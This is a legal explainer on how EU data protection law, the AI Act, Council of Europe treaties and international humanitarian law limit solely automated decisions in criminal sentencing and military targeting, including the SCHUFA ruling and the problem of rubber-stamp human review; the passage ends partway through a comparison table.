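# Legal limits on fully automated decisions in lethal targeting and criminal sentencing

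## What a solely automated decision is, and why the law asks for a person

Several legal systems forbid or restrict decisions about people that a machine makes alone. The best-known rules are in European data protection law and cover decisions as ordinary as refusing a loan. Lawyers and diplomats now argue over similar limits in two settings with far more serious consequences: criminal sentencing and the choice of whom or what to attack in war.

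In one hypothetical case, a judge is about to sentence a man for burglary. The file includes the result of a risk assessment tool, which is software or a scoring sheet that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. The tool places the man in the highest risk band. The judge reads the result, hears defence counsel and passes sentence. In another case, software at a military headquarters has gone through phone records and movement data and proposed a man as a target. An officer looks at the entry and approves it.

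On paper, a person made the decision in both cases. Whether that is true in practice depends on facts the paperwork may leave out. The judge may have weighed the score against everything else in the file, or may never have departed from such a score. The officer may have checked the underlying intelligence, or may have had only a few seconds and no access to it.

### The basic terms

In this field, a decision is a stance that someone adopts towards a particular person and is likely to act on. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Bygrave (2000) read the word in roughly this way when he analysed the first EU-wide rule on automated decisions, and he thought it should be read broadly. An output does not fall outside the rule just because it is called a plan or advice. A decision can also leave everything as it was, as when an employer gives applicants psychometric tests and hires none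 of them. Bygrave also thought that software could produce a decision with nobody present, either because its logical steps are close enough to human reasoning or because the programmer counts as the decision-maker.

Profiling means inferring a person's characteristics, usually behavioural ones, and treating the person accordingly. Bygrave split it into generating a profile, by searching data for patterns, and applying that profile to an individual. With a risk assessment tool, the developers identify which traits correlated with reoffending among past offenders, and court staff then score the defendant on those traits. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, uses the word more narrowly, for automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as reliability, health or movements. A bank that refuses credit after software has analysed the customer's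 payment history has profiled the customer, whereas a cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty has not.

A solely automated decision is a decision about a person in which no human has a real influence on the outcome. Bygrave judged this by whether anyone actively assesses the machine's result before it becomes a decision. He rejected a stricter reading of "solely", under which any human involvement would exempt a decision, because people write the programs and the rule would then cover almost nothing. European courts and regulators have since built a more detailed legal test on the same idea.

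The opposite of a solely automated decision is one with meaningful human involvement, in which a reviewer has the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome, and uses them. The difficult case between the two is nominal review, which lawyers also call rubber-stamping, where a human step exists on paper but does not affect the outcome. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a 2026 article on the European case law, links nominal review to reviewers who lack criteria for interpreting the system's output or authority to depart from it.

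Even a conscientious person's review can become nominal through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information contradicts it. Psychologists have measured this bias in experiments.

### Three arrangements of person and machine

Software can make and carry out a decision without a person. A lender's software, for example, can turn down an application and send the refusal before anyone at the company is awake. The military equivalent is an autonomous weapon system, which identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening in those steps.

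In other systems, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The judge and the officer both use this kind of software, called a decision-support system. It recommends an outcome or a target and leaves the formal decision to them, so no attack follows if the officer is away from the desk.

Under supervision, the machine instead proceeds by itself while a person watches and may intervene. For example, the crew of an air-defence battery lets it fire at incoming rockets but keeps the means to stop it. If the crew is distracted, the battery keeps firing. Writers in English often describe the human as "out of the loop" when the machine acts alone, "in the loop" when a person must approve the action, and "on the loop" when a person supervises.

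Requiring a person to approve each decision does not reliably give that person more influence than the other arrangements do. Someone who clears hundreds of items an hour with an "approve" button may influence less than a supervisor who follows a handful of cases closely and halts one of them. But under supervision, each decision that goes through without anyone assessing it fits the definition of a solely automated decision, even if a person was on duty throughout.

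### Where the rule comes from

The rule began in France. In early 1974 the press attacked a government project called SAFARI, which would have used a single identifier for each person across all public registers. The prime minister stopped ministries from linking further files without his permission and asked for a commission of inquiry. The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) reported in June of the following year that it had found few actual violations of liberty by computer. It was worried about the future, partly because computers had a reputation for never making mistakes. It expected this reputation to give their results an authority that the people using them would usually have an interest in invoking.

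The commissioners did not object to automation as such. They thought it harmless to pay wages by computer, since this meant applying precise general rules to objective data, and they thought computers useful for preparing a decision so long as a person then exercised judgement before settling it. In their view, leaving the appraisal of human situations entirely to the machine would be a *démission*, an abdication. In a later chapter they described how this might happen to a competent official. Specialists build a mathematical model to guide a policy choice. The official who must answer for the choice generally cannot analyse the model, and has only common sense with which to question an imposing mass of figures. Power then passes to the specialists without anyone having decided that it should. The commissioners' examples were transport systems and river basins, but the description also fits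 a judge with a risk score rather well.

Parliament adopted the resulting law in December 1977, and it took effect as the act of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), contains two prohibitions that differ by one word. A court decision that appraises human behaviour may not have as its basis (*pour fondement*) automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision of the same kind may not have such processing as its *sole* basis (*pour seul fondement*). An employer could therefore use a computerised profile if something else also supported the decision. At least on the plain wording, a court could not base its decision even partly on one. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing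 whose results are invoked against them. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) kept the stricter wording for courts when the French parliament revised the act.

Few countries copied the French rule at first. Portugal did in 1991 and Spain in 1992, and then the EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. The article told member states to give every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions. In Bygrave's analysis four conditions had to hold together:

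- someone, or something, had made a decision;
- the decision had legal effects for the person or affected the person significantly;
- it rested solely on automated data processing;
- the processing served to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

The right applied only if every condition was met, and Bygrave compared the provision to a house of cards. The right also had exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a statute authorised with safeguards. The directive did not require an outright ban. Belgium enacted one, but Norway left it to individuals to invoke the right. The directive dropped the French distinction between courts and other decision-makers, and it did not apply to the state's activities in criminal law.

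In 2016 the EU replaced the 1995 directive with the GDPR and adopted a separate Law Enforcement Directive for police, prosecutors and criminal courts. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It is worded as a right, and for years lawyers disputed whether the person had to invoke it. The EU's Court of Justice settled the dispute in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which treated Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Those safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention.

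A recent package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, included a proposal to weaken Article 22. An early compromise draft among the member states left that proposal out, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. The member states agreed on their position on the data protection changes on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament must also agree before the law can change.

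War has a separate body of law, called international humanitarian law (IHL) or the law of armed conflict. It has no article on automated decisions, and its three basic principles are older than the technology now in dispute. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call the attack off if it proves unlawful. States wrote these rules down in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in June 1977, six months before the French parliament passed its computer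 law. The drafters assumed human attackers, and the main legal question about software in targeting is how much of the judging those attackers may leave to a machine.

### Why require a person

Lawmakers and scholars have given several reasons for the human requirement, and they do not all survive the same tests.

One reason the law asks for a person is dignity. Bygrave saw the worry about mistaken machines as resting on a concern for personal integrity, and ultimately for human dignity. Organisations increasingly deal with a person's "data shadow" (the European Commission's phrase from 1990), which is sparse and often misleading. Bygrave argued that merely being judged by a machine might be insulting enough to count as a significant effect, at least where nobody could reasonably expect or justify such treatment. This argument applies even if the machine is right, so better software will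 not resolve it. It is also the easiest reason to dispute, since a defendant who faces a prejudiced judge might prefer the machine. Bygrave accepted that one person's feelings could not decide the matter, and asked whether a considerable number of other people would find the reaction reasonable.

A more practical reason is that a person may notice errors a computer would miss. The Commission informatique et libertés observed that a computer can detect contradictions in its data and faults of pure logic, but has no capacity for astonishment when faced with false data or with an inference that is formally valid but morally or legally objectionable. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) had a related danger in mind, discrimination arising from sensitive data, when it urged extreme reserve about artificial intelligence in criminal cases. But human review improves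 accuracy only if the errors it removes outweigh those it adds when reviewers overturn correct recommendations, and that will vary with the task and the reviewer.

In 1990 the European Commission gave most weight to the chance to be heard, describing the draft of what became Article 15 as protecting a person's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. Bygrave inferred that the people formally responsible for a decision must receive the person's point of view and take it into account before the decision is final. In a courtroom this is close to the ordinary right to a fair hearing. It hardly applies in war, where an attacker does not hear from the target before striking. The case for a human in targeting therefore has to rest on the other reasons, which are arguably more pressing because the person under attack has no way to point out a mistake.

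Accountability is another reason to require a person. In 1992 the European Commission warned that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", to which a decision-maker may attach too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". A named person who decides can give reasons, and a superior or an appeal court can examine those reasons and hold the person to account.

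Nominal review defeats the first three of these purposes. The machine's decision about the defendant or target takes effect unchanged, under a human signature that hides its source. Nobody checks it for errors. The defendant may speak, but only to someone who will not or cannot change the result.

The damage to accountability is harder to see, because a judge or officer still signs the order. A court can summon that person, and a state can discipline them, but they cannot honestly explain why this sentence or this target was right, since they never formed a view. Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The French commissioners had already noticed that control can pass to the people who build the model while the official remains answerable for the outcome, and a rubber stamp makes that arrangement look proper.

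## Finding which law governs a decision

A judge who sentences with a risk score and an officer who approves a target may use software from the same supplier. In an EU member state, data protection law binds the judge but does not govern the officer's decision to strike. A lawyer therefore has to work out which rules apply before asking whether the human's role in the decision is real.

### Four questions

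Four facts usually determine which law governs a decision. It is best to establish them separately for each step, because the governing law may change each time data or software changes hands. For example, a telecoms company may store a phone's location, an intelligence service may obtain the record, and an air force may use it to find the phone's owner.

1. Who decides? In data protection law the key body is the controller, which determines why and how someone processes the data. This is often the decision-maker, but a supplier can be the controller for its own part of the work.
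2. For what purpose? Punishing a crime, defending the state and selling a product fall under different laws, even when the same body does more than one of them.
3. On whose data? Data protection law covers only information about identifiable people. An air-defence battery that tracks incoming rockets processes none, whereas software that follows a particular man's phone does.
4. Under which state's jurisdiction? The GDPR binds controllers established in the EU, wherever the people in their data live. It binds controllers elsewhere mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor behaviour there. Treaties bind only the states that have joined them.

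The second question decides most cases, and most of the exclusions below depend on it.

### What the GDPR leaves out

The GDPR starts from a very wide scope, covering any processing of personal data by wholly or partly automated means, in public and private bodies alike. Article 2(2) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) then removes four kinds of processing:

- (a) processing in the course of an activity that falls outside the scope of EU law;
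- (b) processing by member states when they act under the EU's common foreign and security policy;
- (c) a person's purely personal or household processing;
- (d) processing by competent authorities to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to execute criminal penalties, including protection against threats to public security.

Point (a) does not mention war, but Recital 16 gives national security as an example of an activity outside EU law. A recital is a paragraph of the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles but is not itself a rule. National security is outside EU law because the EU has only the powers its members have given it, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security solely to each member state.

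Point (b) covers operations under the EU's own foreign and defence policy, such as a naval mission with an EU mandate. A strike under purely national command, or under NATO, does not obviously fall under point (b), so its exclusion rests on point (a).

Point (d) excludes some processing from the GDPR because another EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers it. Both laws were adopted on the same day.

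### Police, prisons and criminal courts

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) applies only if a competent authority processes the data for one of the purposes in point (d). A competent authority is a public authority with powers over crime or criminal penalties, or another body that national law has given such powers. Recital 11 includes judicial authorities as well as the police. Recital 12 also covers coercion at demonstrations, big sporting events and riots, and police work that begins before anyone knows whether there has been a crime.

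The same authority can therefore be under the directive for some tasks and the GDPR for others. If a police force uses software to sort job applications, for example, the GDPR governs the sorting. Private bodies can also fall under either law. A bank that keeps transaction records for possible criminal investigations remains under the GDPR, while the directive governs detectives' use of the records they receive. A company that processes data on behalf of the police must be bound by a contract or other legal act, and the directive's provisions on processors apply to it.

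Like all directives, this one works through national legislation, so a defendant who objects to an automated decision will normally rely on the national statute that puts Article 11 into effect. These statutes differ from country to country.

The European Union directive covers criminal courts, with two adjustments. Under recital 20, member states may specify in their rules of criminal procedure how courts process personal data. Article 45(2) also requires states to keep data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. The GDPR contains the same bar for the courts it covers, and its recital 20 gives judicial independence as the reason.

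That bar limits who may enforce the law against a judge, but the law still applies. The data protection authority must decline a complaint that a court let software settle the sentence, so a defendant who believes this happened has to argue the point on appeal or before any special body the state has set up within its judiciary.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's directive excludes activities outside EU law, in the same words as the GDPR. Recital 14 goes further and mentions "agencies or units dealing with national security issues", which seems to exclude activities based only on which body carries them out. The Court of Justice has since rejected that approach for the GDPR, and it would probably do the same for the directive because the two articles share their wording.

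### Does Article 22 reach a military target?

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a member state's armed forces choose whom to attack in a military operation, because the GDPR as a whole does not cover such decisions. The Court of Justice has never had to decide this exact point, and there is a serious argument for the opposite view.

That argument starts from the Court's narrow reading of the national security exclusion. In *Privacy International* (C-623/17, 2020), the British government cited national security to defend a law that let ministers order telecoms companies to pass bulk traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies. The Court held that EU law applied because the companies had to process the data to obey. Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* draws a general rule from the case law: a measure comes under EU rules once it imposes obligations on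 private firms in a field that EU law touches. If a state does everything itself, its national law, its constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights apply instead.

In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (Case C-439/19, 2021), a Latvian road safety body was disclosing drivers' penalty points to anyone who could supply the driver's national identification number. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that exceptions to the GDPR must be read strictly. Article 2(2)(a) excludes only processing by state authorities in an activity intended to safeguard national security, or in an activity of the same category. An activity does not qualify merely because only a state would carry it out.

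In January 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended this reasoning to an Austrian parliamentary committee in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK*. The committee was investigating political influence over the country's counter-terrorism office. A police undercover investigator who gave evidence asked for anonymity, but parliament published the minutes on its website with his full name. The Court held that political scrutiny of a security service did not appear to be a national security activity in itself. The GDPR's national security exclusion depends on the kind of activity, not on who carries it out, so even an authority whose main work is national security remains under the GDPR for its other activities.

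A claimant could use these rulings to argue that EU law covers a target list just as it covers a register of penalty points. The exclusion is interpreted strictly, wearing a uniform is not enough to trigger it, and a government cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security.

The argument fails at the last step. The disputed activities in the rulings were a telecoms company's processing, road safety, and a parliament's scrutiny of the executive, not defence of the state. Selecting targets in a military operation is the central case the exclusion is meant to cover, so it remains excluded even on a strict reading. The Latvian ruling supports this, because the Court of Justice of the European Union traced points (a) and (b) back to the 1995 directive, which had listed defence and state security by name among its exclusions. The judges used that history to avoid widening the exclusion,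 but it also shows that the exclusion covers defence.

A dispute over a soldier's pay shows roughly which army activities EU law covers. A Slovenian non-commissioned officer spent seven days a month on continuous guard duty and wanted overtime pay for the stand-by hours. According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-742/19* (2021), the EU's working time rules can cover military staff in administration, maintenance, repair and health services, but not operational training or operations involving a military commitment. By analogy, Article 22 probably applies when an army lets software reject applicants for a clerical job, but it does not apply to the army's targeting cell.

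Even if a court disagreed about the scope, it would not necessarily find a breach. Article 23 of the GDPR allows a state to restrict the rights in Articles 12 to 22 by legislation to safeguard national security or defence. The restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate. A government that lost on scope could therefore legislate, and the dispute would then be about proportionality.

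The claimant's best remaining option is a claim against a private supplier. Suppose a company in the EU analyses phone data, scores how likely each person is to be a fighter, and sells the scores to an army. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the company might be taking a solely automated decision before any officer sees the person's name.

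It is unclear whether the GDPR applies to the company. The Latvian ruling limits the exclusion to processing by state authorities, which favours the claimant. Under the Austrian ruling, the exclusion depends on the activity, whether the body is public or private, so a contractor following the army's instructions might also be excluded. The claim looks stronger against a company that builds its scores independently and later sells them to a military customer. A successful claim would give the claimant a remedy against the scoring, but Article 22 would still not govern the decision to strike.

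The United Kingdom reaches a similar result in a different way. Article 2 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) expressly covers activities that used to fall outside EU law, and the country no longer needs an exclusion for matters outside EU powers because it has left the EU. The Data Protection Act 2018 then allows exemptions from individuals' rights where national security or defence requires them. A British claimant therefore argues about whether the exemption is required, and does not first have to show that the regulation applies, as a claimant in an EU state must.

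### The AI Act's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Under Article 2(3), as reproduced in *Article 2 Scope*, it does not apply to systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies to any type of entity, including private contractors as well as ministries. It also covers systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

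According to recital 24, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the act excludes military uses of AI because public international law governs defence policy and is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is separate from the data protection amendments still under negotiation, amended the act in July 2026. It changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the military exclusion.

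A system excluded from the AI Act may still fall under data protection law. The Act expressly leaves the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive unaffected, and the GDPR's own exclusion is narrower where private firms are involved. On the law blog Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou describes data protection law as a possible safety net for all AI systems except those that process no personal data and those that process data about people outside the EU. The second exception is too broad, because the GDPR covers processing by a company established in the EU even when the data is about people in Gaza or Sudan, unless another exclusion applies.

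### The Council of Europe's two treaties

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the EU, with 46 member states, and two of its treaties bear on automated decisions.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on artificial intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. It covers AI used by public authorities or by private actors on their behalf, and leaves each state some choice over how to address other private uses. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law. Matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether. The convention could therefore cover an intelligence service's watchlist if the state chose to apply it, but not a military target list.

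Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, has the broader reach. Article 9 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, unless the decision-maker takes their views into consideration. A law can authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. The convention has no general exclusion for defence or national security, and each state must apply it to all processing subject to its jurisdiction. Its wording therefore covers an army's target list, at least where the state has jurisdiction over the processing.

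Article 11 permits exceptions to that right for purposes that include national security, defence, criminal justice and the independence of the judiciary. An exception must have a basis in law, respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. A state that wanted to exempt its army from Article 9 would have to legislate and be ready to justify the exemption. Article 9 comes closer to covering targeting decisions than any other data protection rule discussed here, though a right to have one's views considered is hard to apply to someone who must not know that an attack is coming.

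Convention 108+ was still not in force at the end of 2025. The protocol that creates it needs 38 ratifications and was several short, so anyone who wants to rely on Article 9 should check the current count with the Council of Europe's treaty office. The 1981 convention is in force but contains no right concerning automated decisions.

### Six cases

The table assumes an EU member state and data about identifiable people. "Directive" means the national law that implements the Law Enforcement Directive.

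| Decision | Governing law | Reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal court passes sentence with the help of a risk score | Directive and national criminal procedure; the AI Act for the software | The court is a judicial authority acting on a criminal offence | A civil court hearing a damages claim is under the GDPR |
| A prison service scores a prisoner for parole | Directive; the AI Act for the software | Release decisions form part of executing a criminal penalty | If a landlord later uses the score to refuse a tenancy, the GDPR governs the refusal |
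| A police drone picks out a suspect in a crowd | Directive; the AI Act for the software; human rights law on any use of force | The police are protecting public security | A drone that only counts heads and identifies nobody processes no personal data |
| An army strikes a person in an armed conflict | International humanitarian law, human rights law where it applies, and national military law | The activity is defence, outside the GDPR, the directive and the AI Act | The army's payroll and routine recruitment remain within EU law |
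| An authority puts a name on a counter-terrorism watchlist | Directive if the police keep the list to prevent or prosecute crime; national law and human rights law if an intelligence service keeps it for national security | The purpose of the list decides | An airline that checks passengers against it is under the GDPR for its own processing |
| A private firm supplies data for targeting | Probably the GDPR for the firm's own collection and sale; international humanitarian law for the attack | The firm is not a state authority, but its work may form part of a military activity | A firm that acts only on the army's instructions has a better claim to the exclusion |

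The watchlist is the hardest to classify, because terrorism is both a crime and a threat to the state. "Public security" in the directive and "national security" in the exclusion overlap in ordinary speech, and one agency may pursue both. A lawyer would therefore look at the statutory basis for the list and at what happens to the people on it, rather than rely on the agency's name. If the usual consequence is arrest and prosecution, the directive is the natural starting point. If an intelligence service uses the list to direct covert surveillance, national law is more likely to govern.

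For the private firm, the contract matters as much as the technology. It may show who chose the people to follow, who set the criteria, and whether the firm could sell the same analysis to others. A firm that chose the people and the criteria itself will find it hard to present its work as the army's.

### When a tool changes hands

A product's legal status can change with its use. For example, a company might sell shopping centres video software for finding known shoplifters. The AI Act applies to the product, and the GDPR applies to the shops that use it. If an army then buys the same software and runs it on drone footage to find enemy commanders, recital 24 places that use outside the AI Act, whether or not the software is modified. The company still has duties for the version it sells to shops, but they give a person in the drone footage no claim against the army under the act.

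Conversely, if the army lends its system to the police for a summit, even for one weekend, the AI Act applies to that use. The police must make sure the system complies, unless it already does. The Law Enforcement Directive also applies to the footage. A supplier that markets one system to both military and police customers must comply from the start, although the military use remains excluded from the Act.

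Being outside Article 22 does not by itself free an officer to let the machine decide. The exclusions place the decision under another body of law, which for an attack in armed conflict is international humanitarian law. The people who plan and approve the attack must meet its requirements, whatever software they use.

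## Deciding whether a decision is solely automated under EU law

Where EU data protection law applies, as it does when a criminal court in a member state uses a risk score in sentencing, the next step is to work out whether a machine made the decision alone. Criminal courts come under Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which uses nearly the same words as Article 22 of the GDPR. The main rulings are on Article 22, so a lawyer will usually start there even in a criminal case.

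Article 22(1) covers a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) divides this into three conditions, all of which must hold for the article to apply. The court's leading judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case.

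### A decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". In SCHUFA the Court read the word broadly, partly because recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". The recital gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The Court concluded that the word can cover many acts that affect a person in different ways, including the result of a calculation. A number can therefore be a decision even if the company that produced it regards it as information for someone else to use.

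### Based solely on automated processing

Most arguments about the human role concern this condition. The EU's national data protection authorities, acting together as the Article 29 Working Party, explained how they interpreted it in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), known to lawyers as WP251. The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed the guidelines.

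According to the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Working Party also told controllers to record in their data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

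A sentencing judge clearly has the authority, but may lack the competence if the supplier keeps the tool's weightings secret, because the judge may then be unable to tell a sound score from a faulty one. The duty to consider all the relevant data is probably the most useful part of the guidance in practice. An official who sees only a name and a risk band cannot comply with it, however senior or well trained.

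The guidelines set no minimum time for a review and no minimum rate of disagreement with the machine. This is sensible, since a careful reviewer might agree with a good system nearly every time, but it means a controller cannot use a single figure to prove compliance. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

### Legal or similarly significant effects

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The Working Party's examples include losing housing benefit, having a contract cancelled and being refused entry at a border. An effect is similarly significant if it could seriously alter a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions about credit, jobs, health care and education can all qualify. Most targeted advertising does not, but the Working Party said that repeatedly showing advertisements for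 high-interest loans to people in financial difficulty might.

A prison sentence clearly meets this condition, but earlier steps in a criminal case are harder to classify. For example, if software ranks burglary reports and detectives read the highest-ranked ones first, they may never investigate a victim's low-ranked report, depending on how many reports they get through.

The 1995 rule also applied only if the processing served to evaluate personal aspects of the individual. Article 22 mentions profiling only as something the processing may include. The Working Party gave the example of speeding fines issued purely on camera evidence, which are automated decisions but need not involve profiling. Recital 71 still refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects", but this gives a controller only a fairly weak argument that the older condition survives, because a recital cannot add a condition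 that the article leaves out.

### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision in three situations:

- (a) the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- (b) EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- (c) the person has given explicit consent.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held in SCHUFA that the authorising law must provide the same minimum rights. That law must also require sound statistical methods, measures to correct inaccuracies and reduce errors, data security, and protection against discrimination. The processing must still comply with the GDPR's general principles and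 have a lawful basis, so a statute cannot make an automated decision lawful merely by permitting it.

Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. An automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In both cases, the controller needs suitable safeguards.

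The legal effect of human involvement depends on when it happens. If a person properly assesses the case before the decision is final, Article 22 does not apply. If the decision is solely automated but allowed under an exception, the affected person can ask for human intervention afterwards. A company that lets customers appeal to a member of staff has provided a safeguard, but its original decisions are still solely automated and need an exception.

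### Prohibition or right

Before SCHUFA, lawyers who thought that Article 22 only lets people object could cite both its wording and its place in the GDPR. It is in the same chapter as the rights of access and erasure, which people have to invoke themselves. On that reading, a lender could automate every refusal until an applicant complained.

The Working Party read the article as a general prohibition, not just a right to object. The exception for explicit consent supports this reading, since a right to object would hardly need an exception for people who have agreed. A prohibition is also more practical, because people often do not know that software has decided their case.

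The SCHUFA judges agreed with the Working Party and held that the prohibition applies even if no individual invokes it. A controller must therefore have a valid exception before it automates the decision, and a data protection authority can act even if no affected person has objected.

### SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies businesses with information on people's creditworthiness. It scores each person by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

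OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions about contracts. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her request. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

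SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision and that SCHUFA had only helped to prepare it. However, the Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU accepted this finding. It did not describe what any bank employee had done with OQ's application or ask whether that employee could have approved the loan.

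The judges instead applied the three conditions to the score. A score can be a decision because the term "decision" is broad. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA had produced the score automatically. It affected OQ significantly because the recipient "draws strongly" on such scores. SCHUFA had therefore taken an automated decision. A bank employee who looked at the file later could not change that, because SCHUFA's decision already existed when the score reached the bank.

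The Court was trying to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA, even though its score largely settled the outcome. OQ could not have obtained a full explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank generally would not have had the information.

SCHUFA therefore needed an exception for its scoring. The only possible basis the Wiesbaden court identified was a German statute on credit scores. The court doubted whether the statute was sufficient, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

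### What "draws strongly" leaves open

In SCHUFA, it was enough that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but the Court set no lower limit. It is therefore unclear whether a lender that follows the score in seven cases out of ten draws strongly on it. The Court also wrote that the score played a "determining role", as if this meant the same as drawing strongly on it, although a factor can weigh heavily in a decision without determining it.

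It is also unclear whether the test depends on how lenders generally use a score or on how each lender uses it. The Wiesbaden court described what lenders normally do, which suggests that a general pattern is enough. A score might then be a solely automated decision even if one loan officer examined the whole file. If each lender's conduct were assessed separately, a credit agency could not know whether it was taking such a decision until the lender had acted.

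According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), whether a SCHUFA score was a decision at all was less clear than the other points, and the Court relied on the referring court's description to settle it. The next case may therefore depend more on evidence than on legal argument. A claimant will want records of how often the recipient departed from the score, and so will a controller if the records are favourable.

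Courts may also hesitate to extend the ruling to scores that an organisation produces for itself. The judges stressed that three parties were involved and that the information was split between two of them. A prison service that scores its own prisoners both produces the score and makes the final decision. A court could treat that score as preparation and ask only whether the final decision had real human involvement. The broad definition of a decision supports the opposite conclusion, so the outcome would be uncertain.

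A convicted defendant could use SCHUFA to argue that a risk score was itself the decision because judges almost always follow it. This would be harder to prove than in consumer credit because risk assessment tools often count previous convictions, as judges do when they sentence without one. Long sentences for people in the highest band might show that judges draw strongly on the score, or only that the tool and the judges both take account of the same criminal record. The most useful evidence would be cases where the score and the rest of the file supported different sentences.

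### The explanation a person can demand

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

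The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The judges suggested that a company might explain how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. For example, an applicant could learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for longer.

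Companies cannot refuse such an explanation merely by invoking trade secrets. A company that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had normally ruled out access that would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that a member state may not settle the balance in advance.

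The explanation is meant to help people use their rights under Article 22(3), since they cannot sensibly contest a result without knowing how it was reached. But the duty to explain is tied to solely automated decisions. A controller that can show meaningful human involvement does not have the same duty, although the person can still ask for a copy of the data. This gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer, who would appear to remove both the prohibition and the duty to explain. Authorities therefore have to check what the reviewer does before accepting that Article 22 does not apply.

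### Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive

The two provisions have the same core, but the differences matter to a defendant.

| Element | Article 22 GDPR | Article 11 of the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Worded as a right; the Court reads it as a prohibition | Requires member states to enact a prohibition |
| Decision | Broad, and can include a score | Same word, so probably the same meaning |
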